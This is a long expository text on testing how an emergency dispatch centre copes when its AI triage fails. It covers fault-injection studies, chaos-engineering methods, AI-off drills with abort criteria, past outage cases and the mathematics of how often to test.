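When several agents share the work, a fault in one message can mislead all the agents that come after it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into such messages while agents worked on 100 tasks, including web shopping, office work and software repair. They used three models and three ways of arranging the agents. Of 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80% ended in a failed task. (They also cite AgentChaos, a tool that alters the replies of the model itself.)

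How the agents were arranged mattered much more than which model they used. In a sequential arrangement, each agent passes its work to the next, and in a hierarchical one, a supervising agent hands out the task and collects the result. Agents succeeded in only about 3% of faulted runs under either arrangement. A third arrangement added a direct route from the agent that gathered the evidence to the one that made the decision, and its success rate was 53%. Switching to this arrangement turned between 19% and 27% of failed runs into successes, whereas switching models did so for at most 4.5%.

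This advantage is partly due to the test's design. Most of the faults damaged a message on one route after the evidence existed, so the direct route still carried an intact copy. When the fault struck before the two routes separated, the extra route raised the success rate by less than one percentage point. In a follow-up test where the fault hit every route, none of the 18 runs succeeded. An extra route therefore does not protect against a common-cause failure.

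The most worrying messages were the incomplete ones. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but for incomplete messages the figure was 76.2%. In the dispatch centre, the transcribing agent might send an address and a phone number but omit the words "not breathing". The next agent would receive a seemingly complete message about a man at a pharmacy and could give it a low priority.

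A list of required fields would catch some of these cases. The centre's software could reject any message that doesn't state whether the patient is breathing, then request the missing information from the transcript. In a smaller experiment, Zhou and colleagues found that checking messages and fetching missing evidence raised the success rate with incomplete messages from 55.6% to 100%. The check barely helped when messages never arrived or arrived twice. Those faults required resending messages and discarding duplicates. A centre needs both protections and should test them with different faults.

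The 80% failure rate includes some tasks in which the agent's final answer was right but the required evidence was missing. This standard is strict but reasonable for dispatch, because a supervisor can't check a priority without the information behind it.

### Actions that may already have happened

Some tool calls change things outside the AI. Suppose the triage AI opens an incident for the man at the pharmacy, and the connection drops before the dispatch system confirms it. The centre may send two ambulances if the AI tries again, or none if it treats the first attempt as successful.

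The usual protection against duplicates, called idempotency, is to give each action a permanent identifier so that the receiving system recognises a repeated request and ignores it. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, shows that this solves only part of the problem. Xu took software that carries out an AI's actions, such as adding an alert or updating a ticket, and interrupted it at chosen moments. The tests replayed 96 saved responses from two models, so they show how the surrounding software behaves but not how a live model would react.

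In 200 tests with a crash or a repeated request, three simpler versions of the software each duplicated the action 117 times, and the full version never did. Xu then switched off the step in the full version that checks, after a crash, what the receiving system did. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 tests where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. With the step switched on, it resolved every case. If the dispatch centre's test only counted duplicate ambulances, it would pass a system that can't determine after a crash whether it sent an ambulance.

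On the slower of two machines, the full version completed three actions a second, compared with about 21 for the simplest version. Three a second is still ample for a centre that receives 42 calls an hour. A more serious problem is that the software does not mark an action as complete until it has saved a record of it. When Xu injected faults into that record-keeping, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. A bank might prefer to stop at that point, but a dispatch centre should probably send the ambulance and alert a supervisor, and it has to make that choice before the fault occurs.

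Xu's first tests of lost and delayed replies left no proof that the faults had taken effect, so Xu repeated them with better logging. In the repeated tests, the simpler versions duplicated 66 of 100 actions, and the full version duplicated none.

### Several difficulties at once

Real emergencies combine difficulties. A caller may describe the problem in an unusual way while the address lookup is failing. Gupta (2025), in *ReliabilityBench*, proposes a measure that covers such combinations, called a reliability surface:

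$$R(k, \varepsilon, \lambda) = \text{average over tasks of } P(\text{all } k \text{ attempts succeed})$$

Here $k$ is the number of times the AI attempts each task, $\varepsilon$ is how much the testers have reworded the task, and $\lambda$ is the intensity of the injected faults. Requiring every attempt to succeed tests consistency. An AI that sorts a particular call correctly 90% of the time gets all of five attempts right only 59% of the time, if the attempts are independent. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the instructions include irrelevant details and corrections partway through, as a frightened caller's might. At $\lambda = 0.2$, between 15% and 20% of tool calls go wrong.

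The measure is useful because an AI might handle odd wording or faulty tools separately but fail when they occur together. With two attempts at each task, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 96.9% with neither difficulty and 84% with both.

Gupta's finer comparisons prove little, because they rest on 20 tasks and two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which newer ones have since replaced. Gupta concludes that rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many, do the most damage. Agents passed 75 of 80 runs with rate limits (93.75%) and 77 of 80 with a mixture of faults (96.25%). Even the widest gap between fault types, 75 successes with rate limits against 79 with timeouts, would arise by chance about one time in five. To confirm a real difference of 2.5 percentage points, Gupta would have needed about 1,200 runs of each type. A dispatch centre can borrow the measure, but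 it shouldn't use this ranking to choose which faults to test first.

### What a copy of the system leaves out

A test environment usually lacks a realistic load. Suppose the triage AI can talk to ten callers at once and each call takes a minute, so it can handle ten calls a minute. If slow address lookups add 30 seconds to each call, it can handle fewer than seven. With eight people ringing each minute after a storm, about 40 callers would be waiting after half an hour. A test that plays one call at a time would show only the 30-second delay. Engineers can play many recordings at once, but recorded callers don't hang up and ring again, or interrupt to say that the patient has stopped breathing.

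These tests also leave out real staff. Iannillo and colleagues didn't study people sharing the work with the AI, and He and colleagues used a language model to play the customer. In the example centre, an experienced call-taker might remember that there is no pharmacy on Hill Street and stop the ambulance from going there, while another might accept the address without checking it because the AI has been right all week. The software test can't show which is more likely.

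The copy also usually connects to stand-ins for the phone network, the map provider and the neighbouring county's dispatch system, and these fail only in ways their builders thought of. Timings may not carry over to the real system either. Xu ran the same software on two machines with different hardware and storage, and the full version completed 3 actions a second on one and 42 on the other.

Some faults exist only in the real connections. For example, the triage AI and its backup might reach the internet through the same cable, while the test copy runs both on one server and needs no cable. To find such a fault, the centre has to cut the real connection while dispatchers are at their desks.

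## Running an AI-off drill in a live service

Switching off the AI while real people are calling takes more care than breaking a copy of the system, because a mistake can delay an ambulance. The best-developed method for such tests comes from internet companies, which have deliberately caused faults in their own live services for more than a decade.

### The method from chaos engineering

Chaos engineering means causing faults in a live system as a controlled experiment. It grew out of Chaos Monkey, a Netflix program that shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours so that engineers have to design services that survive the loss. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) sets out the principles behind Chaos Monkey and Netflix's later tests.

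The standard summary, *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, gives four steps and advice on limiting harm and repeating the test. For a dispatch centre, the whole procedure has eight steps.

1. Choose a measure of normal service. Netflix counts how many viewers start a video each second, because this shows whether people can use the service. The centre could measure how long emergency callers wait for a person.
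2. Predict that the measure will hold. The prediction needs a range, since waiting times vary from hour to hour. In *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), any reading outside the range means that the fault has affected the system.
3. Limit who can be affected. Netflix can make a minor feature fail for a small percentage of viewers and leave it working for a control group.
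4. Fix the abort criteria. Netflix may end an experiment when internal measures such as response time get worse, even if viewers have noticed nothing.
5. Cause the failure.
6. Compare the result with the prediction and with the control group.
7. Repair what failed. In Atlanta, a maintenance check in June found a fault in the 911 centre's backup generator, and the generator later failed during a real outage, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Officials*.
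8. Repeat the test, because software and staff change. Netflix rehearsed the loss of a whole cloud region once a month.

The control group is harder to arrange in a dispatch centre than at Netflix, where one group of viewers doesn't affect the other. Callers share one queue, so if dispatchers without AI are slow, callers meant for the other dispatchers also wait longer, and the comparison understates the harm.

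Limits on who is affected can also fail. *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter by Netflix engineers in an O'Reilly book, reports that some experiments spread beyond the few users chosen and that the engineers had to make an emergency stop. Live testing may also be rarer than its reputation suggests. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, found surprisingly few sources on running experiments on live systems, although this is one of the method's main principles.

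### Why Google switched off a service that worked

Google has taken down its lock service, Chubby, to find out who had come to depend on it. A lock service stops programs on different machines from changing the same thing at once. Chubby failed so rarely that other teams built software that couldn't work without it. When it did fail, their services failed too, often in ways the public could see.

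*Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large systems, describes the company's solution. Google sets a target for Chubby's availability. If no real failure has brought availability down to the target in a quarter, engineers take Chubby down on purpose. A team that has carelessly made its service depend on Chubby then finds out within months.

The dispatch centre could have similar dependencies. For example, the program that texts an address to ambulance crews may take it from the AI's transcript, and the engineer who set this up may have left. An AI-off drill would reveal the dependency within one call. The centre could also copy Google's rule that a real outage counts towards the target, and skip a planned drill after a real outage if it recorded how long callers waited.

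The burden of Google's planned outages falls on teams that can fix their own software. In a dispatch centre, it could fall on 911 callers, who can't fix anything, so AI-off drills there need much tighter limits.

### Preparing the drill

The example centre can approach the live drill in four stages and move on only when the previous stage has gone well.

An AI-off drill starts with a discussion exercise. Supervisors and engineers agree on who may stop the drill, how the phone system will route calls around the AI, and which other programs use the AI's output. They should leave with a written answer to each question.

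Next, dispatchers handle simulated calls from recordings without the AI, and the organisers count how many each person completes in an hour. Suppose three dispatchers work a quiet shift with 20 calls an hour, 8 of which the AI normally handles. If each dispatcher can handle 15 calls an hour without AI, Erlang C, the telephone-queue formula, gives an average wait of 26 seconds when all 20 calls go to people. If each can handle only 10, the average wait is 2 minutes 40 seconds, and the centre isn't ready for a live test.

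In the third stage, one desk works without AI during a normal shift. Its dispatcher sees no AI transcripts or suggested priorities, and answers a small share of the calls that the AI would have taken. The desks share a queue, so the centre can't fairly compare their waiting times, but it can compare the priorities that dispatchers assign and how quickly they send help. Detecting a rise in wrong priorities from 5% to 15% takes about 150 calls at the desk without AI and as many at the others. At seven calls an hour, the desk without AI would need about three eight-hour shifts.

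In the last stage, the centre runs a whole quiet shift without AI. The quietest hours are often before dawn, when the vendor's engineers are asleep, so the centre should either choose a quiet daytime shift or pay an engineer to be in the building. Netflix runs Chaos Monkey in working hours so that engineers can respond. Flagler County, Florida, lost its 911 system for 20 to 30 minutes during an upgrade, and its emergency services director told FlaglerLive that staff recovered it quickly because technicians were already on site.

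Besides the three dispatchers on shift, the drill needs these people:

- A drill director, who starts and ends the drill and has no other work that day.
- The shift supervisor, who runs the real service and can also stop the drill.
- A senior dispatcher who listens to calls and corrects a wrong priority at once.
- A timekeeper, who records events and watches the abort criteria.
- An engineer, who can put the AI back in service.
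- Three reserve dispatchers, who take calls only when needed.

Any of them, and any dispatcher, may call a stop. Only the director and the supervisor together may restart.

### What to measure and when to stop

The figures in this table are illustrative. A real centre would take the second column from its own records and agree on the last column with its medical director.

| Measure | Ordinary quiet shift | Prediction with the AI off | Stop the drill if |
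|---|---|---|---|
| Answer time for emergency callers | 6 seconds on average | No higher than usual, with reserves | One caller waits 30 seconds |
| Time from answering a life-threatening call to sending a crew | 75 seconds on average | At most 90 seconds on average | Three calls in a row take over two minutes |
| Wrong priorities | 5% of calls | At most 7% | A life-threatening call stays in a lower category for one minute |
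| Time to safe manual control | Does not apply | 10 minutes | The service is still outside its limits after 15 minutes |

The director should also stop the drill for reasons unrelated to the AI, such as a major fire or a fault in the radio system.

Reserve dispatchers protect callers during the drill but make it easier than a real outage. Having them answer only calls that have already waited 20 seconds mostly solves this problem. It keeps the average wait at about four seconds, slightly less than for people who reach a dispatcher on an ordinary quiet shift. The number of calls the reserves answer then shows how far the three regular dispatchers fell short. By the queue formula, it would be up to 25 of the 160 calls in an eight-hour shift. On an ordinary shift with the AI on, about four callers wait at least 20 seconds.

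All six people will occasionally be busy at once. With these numbers, a caller would wait 30 seconds on roughly one shift in five, and the drill would end early. That rate is acceptable as long as managers don't treat an early stop as a failure. If they do, the next director will be tempted to wait a little longer before stopping.

A single shift gives little evidence about how often calls get the wrong priority. The difference between 5% and 7% is about three calls in 160, which could easily be chance. Answer times and the number of calls picked up by reserves are more informative.

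### Switching off and bringing the AI back

The director should start the drill when nobody is waiting. Sedgwick County, Kansas, did something similar during a real failure in June 2015, when 911 calls were reaching only one desk. According to the county's timeline (Sedgwick County, 2015), staff left for a backup centre at 6:05 a.m. and switched the lines at 6:29, when no one was calling.

The engineer can route calls around the AI instead of shutting it down. The effect on dispatchers is the same, and the engineer can end the drill within seconds if it has to be stopped. Netflix does much the same when it rehearses the loss of a cloud region. It can't take Amazon's equipment offline, so it redirects viewers as if the region had failed. But rerouting won't reveal programs that read the AI's output without staff noticing, because those programs will keep working. Once the routing drill has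 gone well, a later drill should shut the AI down completely to find them.

Before the main drill, the director should practise stopping it. The engineer routes calls past the AI for five minutes, then reconnects the AI and checks that it sorts test calls correctly.

Switching the AI back on needs as much planning as switching it off. In Jefferson County, Washington, the power failed during a monthly test of the 911 centre's backup generator. A surge came as the building switched back to its normal supply, according to Peninsula Daily News' *9-1-1 outage in Jefferson County ‘could have been a total disaster’*. An AI that has been switched off for eight hours may have missed every incident opened in that time. If so, it will treat a second call about a crash that staff already know about as a new event.

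The AI should therefore come back in advisory mode, in which it suggests priorities but people answer every call and make every decision.

1. The engineer loads the current incidents and checks the time stamp on the accident list.
2. The AI sorts a batch of test calls with known answers, as in the detection tests.
3. For the next hour, dispatchers enter their own priority before they see the AI's suggestion, and the timekeeper notes each disagreement.
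4. The AI takes one type of call, such as repeat reports of a known crash, and later the rest.

The reserves stay until the last step is complete. Afterwards, the centre should trace anyone who hung up before reaching a person. After its outage, Flagler County identified ten missed calls from three numbers and sent deputies to check on the callers.

### A drill in which the AI stays on and is wrong

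To test whether dispatchers notice a silent failure, the centre has to leave the AI running and make it give a plausible false answer. It must never give that answer to a real caller, so the organisers have actors make the calls.

An actor calls to say that her father has collapsed and isn't breathing. The injector, which alters results only for the actors' phone numbers, changes the AI's suggestion to "fall, not urgent". The caller's account contradicts this suggestion, so the call-taker has the evidence to reject it before acting on it. An instructor at the dispatch desk intercepts the call so that no ambulance leaves.

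The organisers should record whether the call-taker enters the right priority and, separately, whether she tells anyone about the fault. If she only corrects the priority, she helps that patient, but the faulty AI will still set the priority of the next call. The service passes the drill only if, within a set time, perhaps ten minutes, the supervisor hears about the fault and either takes the AI out of use or limits it to advice.

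The drill also has to include correct suggestions. The organisers might spread twelve actor calls over several shifts, six with a wrong suggestion and six with a correct one. A team that rejects all twelve has caught every fault, but it has also stopped using the AI, so it would lose the AI's help on a busy night.

The main danger is that the injector alters a real call. Before the drill, engineers should test the injector's list of phone numbers in the copy of the system. During the drill, a second dispatcher should check the priority of every real call. Actors should ring only when a dispatcher is free, and hang up if a queue forms.

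### Announced and unannounced drills

If dispatchers know the date of a drill, they can read the procedure the night before and will probably perform better than they would in a real failure. An announced drill still shows whether a prepared team can handle the workload without the AI, which is the right thing to test first. An unannounced drill also shows how long an unprepared team takes to react, but it can go badly wrong.

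Hawaii's false missile alert on 13 January 2018 began as an unannounced drill. *Remarks of James Wiley* (Wiley, 2018) sets out the early findings of the FCC, the US communications regulator. The night supervisor at the state's emergency management agency decided to drill the day shift as it arrived, because it is hard to respond well during a shift change. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the night shift and wasn't in the right place to supervise it. According to an account published by the Senate Commerce Committee, the day supervisor had no written notice and heard about the drill only minutes before.

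The drill opened with a recorded call that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". Contrary to the agency's script, it also included the words "this is not a drill". One officer, who later wrote of hearing only those words, sent a real alert to phones, radios and televisions across the state at 8:07 a.m. The software used the same screen and confirmation question for test alerts and real ones. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system, partly because it had never planned for a false alarm.

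The FCC could not interview this officer or evaluate the officer's account. The other officers on duty understood that it was an exercise. Other agencies told the FCC that they normally schedule drills in advance and keep unannounced ones for special circumstances. Hawaii had run six missile drills in the previous eight days, according to KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*. The FCC concluded that frequent tests without proper safeguards had made a false alert more likely.

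Some drills can go unannounced. Written notice to both supervisors would have prevented the confusion about who was being drilled, and the officers could still have been surprised. The dispatch centre can do the same by telling dispatchers only that a drill will take place some time in the next month, and giving the supervisors, the engineer and neighbouring centres the exact time in writing. The message that starts the drill should include the word "exercise" and nothing that contradicts it. The first whole-shift drill should still be fully announced.

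### What a California sheriff's office requires

Dispatch centres already have procedures for losing their software. Santa Barbara County Sheriff's Office's *Dispatch Center CAD System Failure Procedures* (2019) covers what to do when the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system can't process and dispatch calls. Dispatchers first check other workstations to see whether the fault is general. If it is, they switch to paper call cards immediately, without waiting for permission. Someone then notifies technical support, a neighbouring dispatch centre, crews in the field, and the fire and ambulance duty officers. Once the system is back, dispatchers enter the calls and times from the outage.

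All dispatch staff must review the procedure every quarter. Once a year, the centre must hold a drill to make sure that staff know the procedure and that it "works as documented", and must report any needed corrections to managers. The office's *Dispatch Center 9-1-1 System Failure Procedures* (2019) and *Dispatch Center Radio System Failure Procedures* (2019) contain the same training clause.

This is a sound minimum, and the instruction to change to paper at once is better than many. But the clause doesn't specify what happens in the drill, how long it lasts, how many dispatchers take part or what anyone measures. A ten-minute exercise on one shift would seem to satisfy it, and most dispatchers could go years without practising. The clause also doesn't require a drill in which the phones and the dispatch system fail together, as they might if a network cable broke.

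Santa Barbara has had a real failure of that sort. Noozhawk's *9-1-1 Text Rapid SOS Provided Lifeline to Dispatchers During Outage* reports that a cut fibre cable took down 911 service, and that a "rarely used" program kept the centre running by showing incoming calls that the phones couldn't connect. The centre was fortunate that someone thought of using it. A drill is a cheap way to give every dispatcher practice with such a tool.

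An office that adopts AI triage would also need to change the definition of failure. The 2019 procedure starts when the system can't process and dispatch calls, so it wouldn't start if an AI kept processing calls but put heart attacks at the bottom of the queue.

### Tests that became accidents

Routine tests have disabled 911 centres. In York County, Pennsylvania, a faulty battery caused a power supply to fail during a regular test, and the outage lasted about an hour and a half. The county's director of communications told FOX43 that few people had called, but that this "does not discount the effect it might have on any individual caller". In Callaway County, Missouri, the centre lost all its phone lines during a weekly generator test, according to Fulton Sun's *Callaway County 911 outage still under investigation*. These cases show that a test can break something that nobody meant to test.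 They can't show how often tests cause outages, because newspapers don't report the generator tests that go well.

The extreme case is Chernobyl, where staff were testing on 26 April 1986 whether cooling of the reactor core could continue after a loss of power. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Chernobyl* attributes the weak precautions to poor coordination. The planners thought the test concerned the non-nuclear part of the plant, and nobody alerted the reactor's operators to the nuclear risks.

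The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by an international group of safety experts, describes how the test went wrong. The procedure called for a reactor power of 700 megawatts. When the operators couldn't restore the power to that level, they changed the plan on the spot and began the test at 200 megawatts, with the reactor in a highly unstable state. In the group's view, a test should stop when its procedure won't work as planned, and should not resume until people have evaluated any change to it.

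The emergency shutdown then probably made things worse. It pushed control rods into the core to stop the nuclear reaction, but because of a design fault, rods that started fully withdrawn initially increased the reaction in the lower part of the core. Engineers had discovered this at another plant in 1983, and no one corrected it. The group thinks the rods were probably a decisive factor, though it doesn't claim to be certain what started the power surge. It had blamed mostly the operators in 1986, but its later report puts more emphasis on the reactor's design.

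No dispatch drill could do harm on that scale, but the same two mistakes are possible. If only one reserve dispatcher turns up, or 35 calls an hour arrive instead of 20, the director should postpone the drill instead of adapting it. Stopping the drill could also put callers at risk if it returns calls to an AI with an out-of-date accident list, so the practice stop has to come first.

### Callers who did not agree to take part

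Netflix's viewers don't consent to its experiments either, but the worst outcome for them is a film that won't start. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* accepts "some short-term negative impact" on customers in order to learn from the experiments. Someone whose father has stopped breathing has a much stronger claim to be left out of a test, and a dispatcher can't stop to ask for permission.

Never testing also puts callers at risk. When Oakland's 911 centre lost power in July 2023, its generator started but the switch that should have connected it didn't work. According to SFist's *Oakland's 911 System Fails After Thursday Afternoon Technical Glitch* (2023), the backup battery was reportedly 20 years old and lasted an hour. A planned power cut at a quiet hour, with the neighbouring county ready to take the calls, would very likely have exposed both faults.

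By a rough calculation, running the quiet-shift drill at the example centre without reserves would add about an hour of waiting in total, spread over 160 callers. In the busy-hour outage from the staffing example, 60 calls an hour reach three dispatchers working on paper. Callers wait nine hours in total if three more people join after 30 minutes, but one hour if practice has cut that delay to 10 minutes. Practice would therefore save eight hours of waiting in a single real outage, about as much as eight drills without reserves would add. With reserves, a drill adds almost no waiting.

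The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that practice saves 20 minutes, which no study has measured in a dispatch centre. The total waiting time also doesn't show who bears the risk. Callers on the day of the drill gain nothing from it, and a four-minute delay for one person in cardiac arrest matters far more than a few seconds' delay for each of 160 others. This is why the drill has an abort criterion based on a single caller.

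On balance, a live drill is justified when it keeps each caller's risk close to that of an ordinary shift. The centre should also announce publicly that it holds such drills, have someone outside its management approve the plan, and publish the results, including any harm. If it can't find enough reserve staff to keep the risk to callers that low, it shouldn't run the drill. It should then ask whether it can safely rely on the AI, since in a real outage it would have the same staff and no warning.

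### When to simulate instead

The busiest hour is the most important to test, but a live test is also hardest to defend then. London's ambulance service lost its dispatch system at half past midnight on New Year's Day 2017. Digital Health's *London Ambulance IT down for five hours on NYD* (2017) reported managers' statement that control room staff had been "trained to operate in this way", on paper. Even so, London Ambulance Service's *New Years Day CAD outage report* (2017) acknowledges that the failure, on the busiest night of the year, contributed to delays in reaching patients. The service also investigated the death of a patient during the outage, according to Digital Health's *London Ambulance NY outage linked to high demand* (2017). A drill on a quiet shift could not have shown how well paper would work that night, but no one should switch off a dispatch system on New Year's Eve to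 find out. A dispatch centre can instead bring in off-duty dispatchers and play them the calls from its worst night at full speed.

Simulation should also replace a live test whenever stopping the test wouldn't stop the harm quickly enough. A dispatch centre can return calls to the AI in seconds, but a hospital can't take back a wrong dose that a nurse has given on an AI's recommendation, and a grid operator may not be able to stop a blackout that is already spreading. Testers shouldn't give real callers false answers either, because an ambulance sent to the wrong street takes minutes to turn round.

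A centre that already expects its fallback to fail has no reason to test it on real callers. If three dispatchers can't handle a quiet shift of simulated calls, or the discussion exercise shows that nobody knows how to route calls around the AI, the centre should fix the problem and repeat the simulation before running a live drill.

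## How often to test and how much a passed test proves

A dispatch centre that passes a drill with the AI switched off knows that its fallback worked that day. The fallback can still break a week later, for example when an engineer changes a phone setting, and nobody will notice until the next drill or real outage. How often the centre should test depends mainly on how long it can tolerate an undetected fault in its fallback.

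### The cost of waiting for the next test

Engineers have long dealt with this problem in devices that sit idle until an emergency, such as shutdown valves and standby generators. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguishes known from unknown unavailability. Unavailability is known when staff know that the device is out of service, and unknown when the device has failed and nobody has found out.

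A short calculation gives the unknown kind. Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which the fallback breaks unnoticed and $T$ the interval between tests. Assume for now that every test finds every fault and that staff repair it at once. The chance of a breakage in one interval is then about $\lambda T$. It is equally likely to happen at any moment in the interval, so on average the fallback stays broken for half of it, or $T/2$. The share of time for which the fallback is broken is therefore

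$$U \approx \frac{\lambda T \times T/2}{T} = \frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

Suppose the example centre's fallback breaks once in five years on average, so $\lambda$ is 0.2 per year. With yearly tests, $U$ is about 0.1, so the centre has no working fallback for about 36 days a year. With monthly tests, $U$ is about 0.008, or three days a year. If the AI fails once a year, it would fail while the fallback is broken about once in 10 years with yearly tests and once in 120 years with monthly tests.

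At this rate, the centre would run about 60 of those monthly tests for each fault it found, and a manager might reasonably question their purpose after four years of clean results. In an example from Lundteigen and Rausand, a more reliable device goes through about 56 yearly tests before one reveals a fault. Clean results are normal for a good fallback, so they are a poor reason to test it less often.

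*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses the same formula, taken from the international standard IEC 61508. It adds a rule of thumb that tests should be much more frequent than real demands, or $DT \ll 1$, where $D$ is the number of demands per year. Otherwise real emergencies will expose faults before the tests do. If the AI fails about once a year, yearly drills give $DT = 1$, which breaks the rule, while monthly drills give about 0.08.

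### Faults that a drill cannot reveal

The calculation assumed a perfect test. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, this means that the test conditions match those of a real demand, the test reveals every hidden fault without causing new ones, and repairs leave the device as good as new. They call these assumptions unrealistic, but say they are sometimes realistic enough. The assumptions are not realistic enough for a drill on a quiet shift, which can't show whether the fallback would cope with a storm.

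A test's coverage is the share of hidden faults it can reveal. Rausand and Lundteigen estimate it by listing the ways the device can fail, multiplying each one's share of all failures by the chance that the test would reveal it, and adding up the results. The example centre could estimate the coverage of its quiet-shift drill the same way. The figures here are invented.

| Hidden fault in the fallback | Share of breakages | Chance that the drill reveals it | Contribution to coverage |
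|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchers don't know the procedure | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Forms, maps or passwords are missing or out of date | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Some phone lines no longer route around the AI | 15% | 80% | 12% |
| The fallback can't carry the busy-hour load | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| The fallback now shares a cable with the AI | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 60% |

The other 40% of faults wait for a full test, one that also covers the busy hour and the shared cable. If $C$ is the drill's coverage and $F$ the interval between full tests, then

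$$U \approx \frac{C\lambda T}{2} + \frac{(1-C)\lambda F}{2}$$

With monthly drills and a full test every five years, the first term is 0.005 and the second is 0.2. The second is a little too high, because over five years the chance of a breakage no longer grows in a straight line. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* uses an exact version. At time $t$ after the last full test, with the latest drill at time $t_d$, the chance that the fallback works is

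$$A(t) = e^{-C\lambda (t-t_d)} \; e^{-(1-C)\lambda t}$$

This 2010 formula gives an average unavailability over the five years of 0.22 with yearly drills and 0.18 with either monthly or daily drills. Drills reset only the first factor, so the second keeps falling until the full test.

HSE gives the example of a valve that a plant can close fully only during its shutdown every four years. Without other tests, the valve's unavailability is 0.032. Moving the valve partway every three months cuts that to 0.015, but moving it every hour would cut it only to 0.014. HSE warns that the figures are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. However often the plant runs the partial test, the untested parts keep unavailability above some minimum.

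The example centre would therefore gain more from an extra full test than from extra drills. Holding the full test every year and keeping the monthly drills would reduce the unavailability from 0.18 to about 0.044. The centre could split the full test, playing its worst night's calls to off-duty dispatchers one week and disconnecting the real network cable another week, with the neighbouring county ready to take calls.

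Coverage also depends on whether anyone records what went wrong. Rausand and Lundteigen multiply coverage by a separate factor for how trustworthy the test result is. If the drill's observers miss one fault in five, coverage falls from 60% to 48% and the floor rises from 0.18 to 0.22.

Even the full test misses some faults. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015), a comparison of ways to calculate these figures, has a separate category for failures "only detected by real demands". The centre can't schedule a test for those, so its estimate of unavailability will always be somewhat too low.

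### When testing gets in the way

A test can take the fallback out of use. If engineers disconnect the backup keypad menu for two hours to test it, callers have no menu to fall back on during that time. Let $\tau$ be the length of the test. The unavailability then has two parts:

$$U(T) \approx \frac{\lambda T}{2} + \frac{\tau}{T}$$

Longer intervals increase the first part and reduce the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where $\lambda/2 = \tau/T^2$. This gives the best interval:

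$$T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{\lambda}}$$

Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, a lecture for nuclear engineers at MIT, derives this result with an allowance for repairs. In his example, a component fails once in 10,000 hours, each test takes 25 hours, and one test in a hundred leads to a 60-hour repair. The best interval between tests is then about 716 hours, or roughly a month. For the example centre, with a two-hour test and one breakage in five years, the best interval is about 17 days.

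| Interval between tests | Broken without anyone knowing | Out of use for testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.0003 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| 1 week | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 17 days | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 1 month | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 1 year | 0.100 | 0.0002 | 0.100 |

The exact interval matters little, because anything between a week and a month gives nearly the same total. The formula treats all hours as equal, but the engineers can run the test in a quiet one. If they could reconnect the menu within ten minutes of a real failure, the effective length of the test would be ten minutes and the best interval about five days.

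The formula doesn't apply to an AI-off drill, because the fallback is already running and callers lose nothing if the AI really fails. The number of reserve staff and the risk to callers limit live drills.

Tests can also cause damage. Golay lists wear, new defects and mistakes in putting equipment back into service, and considers human errors typically the most important. Suppose that after one test in a hundred, an engineer forgets to reconnect the keypad menu and nobody notices until the next test. This adds 0.01 to the unavailability, which more than doubles the 0.008 from monthly testing. Testing more often wouldn't reduce this added unavailability, because every test is another chance to forget. The engineer could catch the mistake by making one call through the menu after each test.

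A centre with two fallbacks can spend less time without a working one, for the same number of tests, by testing them at different times of year. Suppose it has the keypad menu and a paper system, each breaks once in five years, and one breakage in ten disables both. If the centre tests both every January, neither works about 2.1% of the time. If it tests the menu in January and the paper system in July, that falls to about 1.2%. Staggering the tests helps because the next repair comes sooner when both have broken separately, and either test can reveal a cause that has disabled both. Lundteigen and Rausand recommend staggering tests this way for safety equipment, as does Golay.

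### What a run of successes proves

Test intervals depend on the breakage rate, and a new centre has to guess that. It can instead count how often handover to people succeeds. If each handover fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below some limit $p$, the centre needs a run so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the probability were $p$:

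$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Successes needed in a row | Time at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 5 | 14 | 1 year 2 months |
| Fails less than once in 10 | 29 | 2 years 5 months |
| Fails less than once in 20 | 59 | 4 years 11 months |
| Fails less than once in 100 | 299 | 25 years |
| Fails less than once in 1,000 | 2,995 | 250 years |

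Twelve monthly drills without a failure are good news, but the probability that a handover fails could still be as high as 22%. A failure rate that high would be alarming in an emergency service.

A different calculation gives a lower chance of failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, use a rule for an observer with no prior knowledge. After $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. They apply it to the track record of a software development method, but it also works for drills. After twelve successes, the chance that the next handover succeeds is 13/14, so the chance that it fails is about 7%. That is a fair estimate for planning next month's drill, but a centre that makes promises to the public should use the 22%, because it is the worst case still consistent with the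 evidence.

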